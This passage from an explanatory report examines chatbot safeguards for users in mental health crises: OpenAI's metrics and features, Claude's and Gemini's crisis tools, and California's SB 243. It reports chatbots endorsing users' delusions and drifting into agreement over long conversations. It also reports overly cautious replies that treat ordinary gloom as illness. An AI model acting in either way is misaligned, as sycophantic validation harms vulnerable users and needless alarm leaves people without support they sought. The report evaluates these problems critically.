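| Poor replies in difficult mental health conversations, rated by clinicians, October 2025 | 39% fewer | GPT-4o |
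| Acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations, rated automatically, October 2025 | 92% | 27% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Reliability in difficult long conversations, October 2025 | Over 95% | No figure in the text |
| Safe replies in long conversations where suicide risk emerges gradually, May 2026 | 50% improvement | No starting rate given |

OpenAI's chart for the "over 95%" figure covers conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions, so the figure seems to answer the August admission only for those requests. A model could refuse all of them and still agree that civilization is ending. The 50 percent improvement is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so any score depends partly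 on who is grading.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test GPT-5. They found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made meaningful improvements at detecting such patterns. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that the guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as advertised, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026).

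### Breaks, routing, memory and other people

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the same investigation, OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed these reminders after a study linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes, but some colleagues doubted the study and the company shelved the idea for months. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that the reminders work. Sleep could help, and Ms. A's first delusions followed 36 hours without it. But if the user returns to the same chat in the morning, the old transcript will still be part of the model's input.

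Routing has a similar limitation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The new model continues a conversation that already contains the old one's concessions, so routing helps only if the new model can recover from them. Reasoning may not be enough, since it made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*. Researchers have also had some success, though only in open-weight models, with activation capping and with prompts that make a model check for delusions.

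Jain and colleagues found that a saved user profile may make a model more agreeable, but a chatbot with no memory can't connect a user's question with a crisis they described last week. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that it keeps for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. In the company's tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and probably wouldn't record that a user had lost hope for the future of society.

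OpenAI also tries to involve other people. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one person for the company to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and may send the contact a short message without details of the chat.

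The feature helps only people who know about it. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) set up a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that companies should ideally offer such a feature to everyone before an emergency. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

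### Anthropic, Google and the companion apps

On Claude's website, a small model called a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with local helplines when it finds them. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers and found that it kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

Some Claude models can also end a conversation. According to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*, Anthropic introduced this feature for rare, extreme cases, mainly as a precaution in case the model has welfare that abuse could harm. ForkLog reported that the user can't continue that chat but can start another. Anthropic told Claude not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm, so it isn't a safeguard for people in despair.

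Google updated its Gemini chatbot in April 2026 while facing a lawsuit over a user's suicide (CTV News, *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide*). Once Gemini detects a possible suicidal crisis, the option to contact a hotline stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. This helps because it doesn't depend on the model repeating its advice. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say that Google has also trained Gemini to avoid reinforcing false beliefs and to gently distinguish a person's experience from objective fact. They give no results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often endorsed delusions in *DelusionEval*.

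Companion app companies have published less about the effects of their changes. In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, which went further than the changes made by the app Pierre used. The ban protects teenagers from long conversations on the service, but it would not have protected an adult like Pierre.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The definition excludes customer service bots and some voice assistants and video game characters, but it could well include a general-purpose chatbot.

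Before a company lets a companion chatbot talk to users, it must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details online. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also make clear that it isn't one.

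If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required companies to remind all users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law on AI companions requires this reminder for adults.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. A high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that it sends helpline numbers to people who don't need them, or that it has many users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

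The law would have done little for the woman who gave up on college, because she is an adult, knows she is talking to a machine and hasn't mentioned suicide. It doesn't require chatbots to correct false beliefs or companies to test their chatbots in long conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues want lawmakers to set standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules for crisis escalation. Regulating how chatbots respond to beliefs would be much harder, since someone would have to decide which gloomy views a chatbot must dispute.

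### What the safeguards cost

Any safeguard that reacts to dark messages will sometimes react to people who don't need it. Believing that humanity is doomed is common and isn't an illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated Sterna and colleagues' fictional user as unwell too early. A climate scientist who describes an accurate forecast and gets a helpline number may conclude that the chatbot can't tell grief from illness, and ignore it later when she needs help. OpenAI (2026) has promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

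For some people the chatbot is the only listener available. Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost, and one couldn't afford even a reduced rate. Another took problems to a chatbot because friends get tired of hearing complaints, but wished there were a person to talk to instead. Participants also described dependence and one-sided validation. The researchers cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health care in the United States. Telling a user to see a therapist may be good advice, but it doesn't help much when they need support immediately.

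Monitoring reduces users' privacy, since Trusted Contact depends on software scanning what people write and on staff reviewing some of it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages, and a former member who felt she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That seems wise, because someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have told nobody if she had expected it to alert someone, but her family didn't know what she had confided because her chats stayed private.

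Suddenly changing a model's character can also hurt users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. A person who confided in GPT-4o for a year may feel its removal as a loss even if its replies were harming them.

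OpenAI has its own reasons to listen to such complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality. Making a model warmer can easily bring back sycophancy, as experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues show, though it doesn't have to.

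### Stepping back or staying

One argument for having chatbots withdraw when a conversation turns dark is that models in *DelusionEval* showed more delusional behaviour as conversations grew longer. A model that has begun to share a user's belief may also fail to detect the problem. A chatbot can suggest stopping after an hour without diagnosing anyone, and the user may then get some sleep or call a friend. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's October 2025 changes, argues that acting clumsily is better than not acting.

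If the chatbot ends the conversation, it can't correct its last concession. The user can open a new chat or a less careful app, and someone who already feels like a burden may take the ending as confirmation. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR she wasn't sure that a bot could help such people overcome their reluctance to reach out. Continuing the conversation also gives the chatbot a chance to correct what it said earlier. Conversations with well-informed chatbots have durably weakened conspiracy beliefs, though those chatbots had not already spent a long conversation agreeing with the user.

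A model can immediately stop developing a user's theory of collapse and still talk to her, for example by asking whether she has eaten, what she has to do tomorrow and whom she could call. If it can do this reliably, it should probably continue the conversation until she has a next step that involves another person, then let the conversation end without asking another question. If it keeps returning to the shared belief, continuing does more harm, and the company should move her to a model that can correct that belief or bring in human help. Anthropic's tests in 2025 suggest that even a leading model often failed to correct itself.

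No published trial seems to have compared a chatbot that suggests stopping early with one that stays and changes the subject to practical matters. Researchers could ethically start with adults who have ordinary climate worries and no sign of crisis. They would randomly assign each person to one of the two chatbots, then ask the next day how they had slept, how certain they were that it was too late, and whether they had talked to anyone about it.
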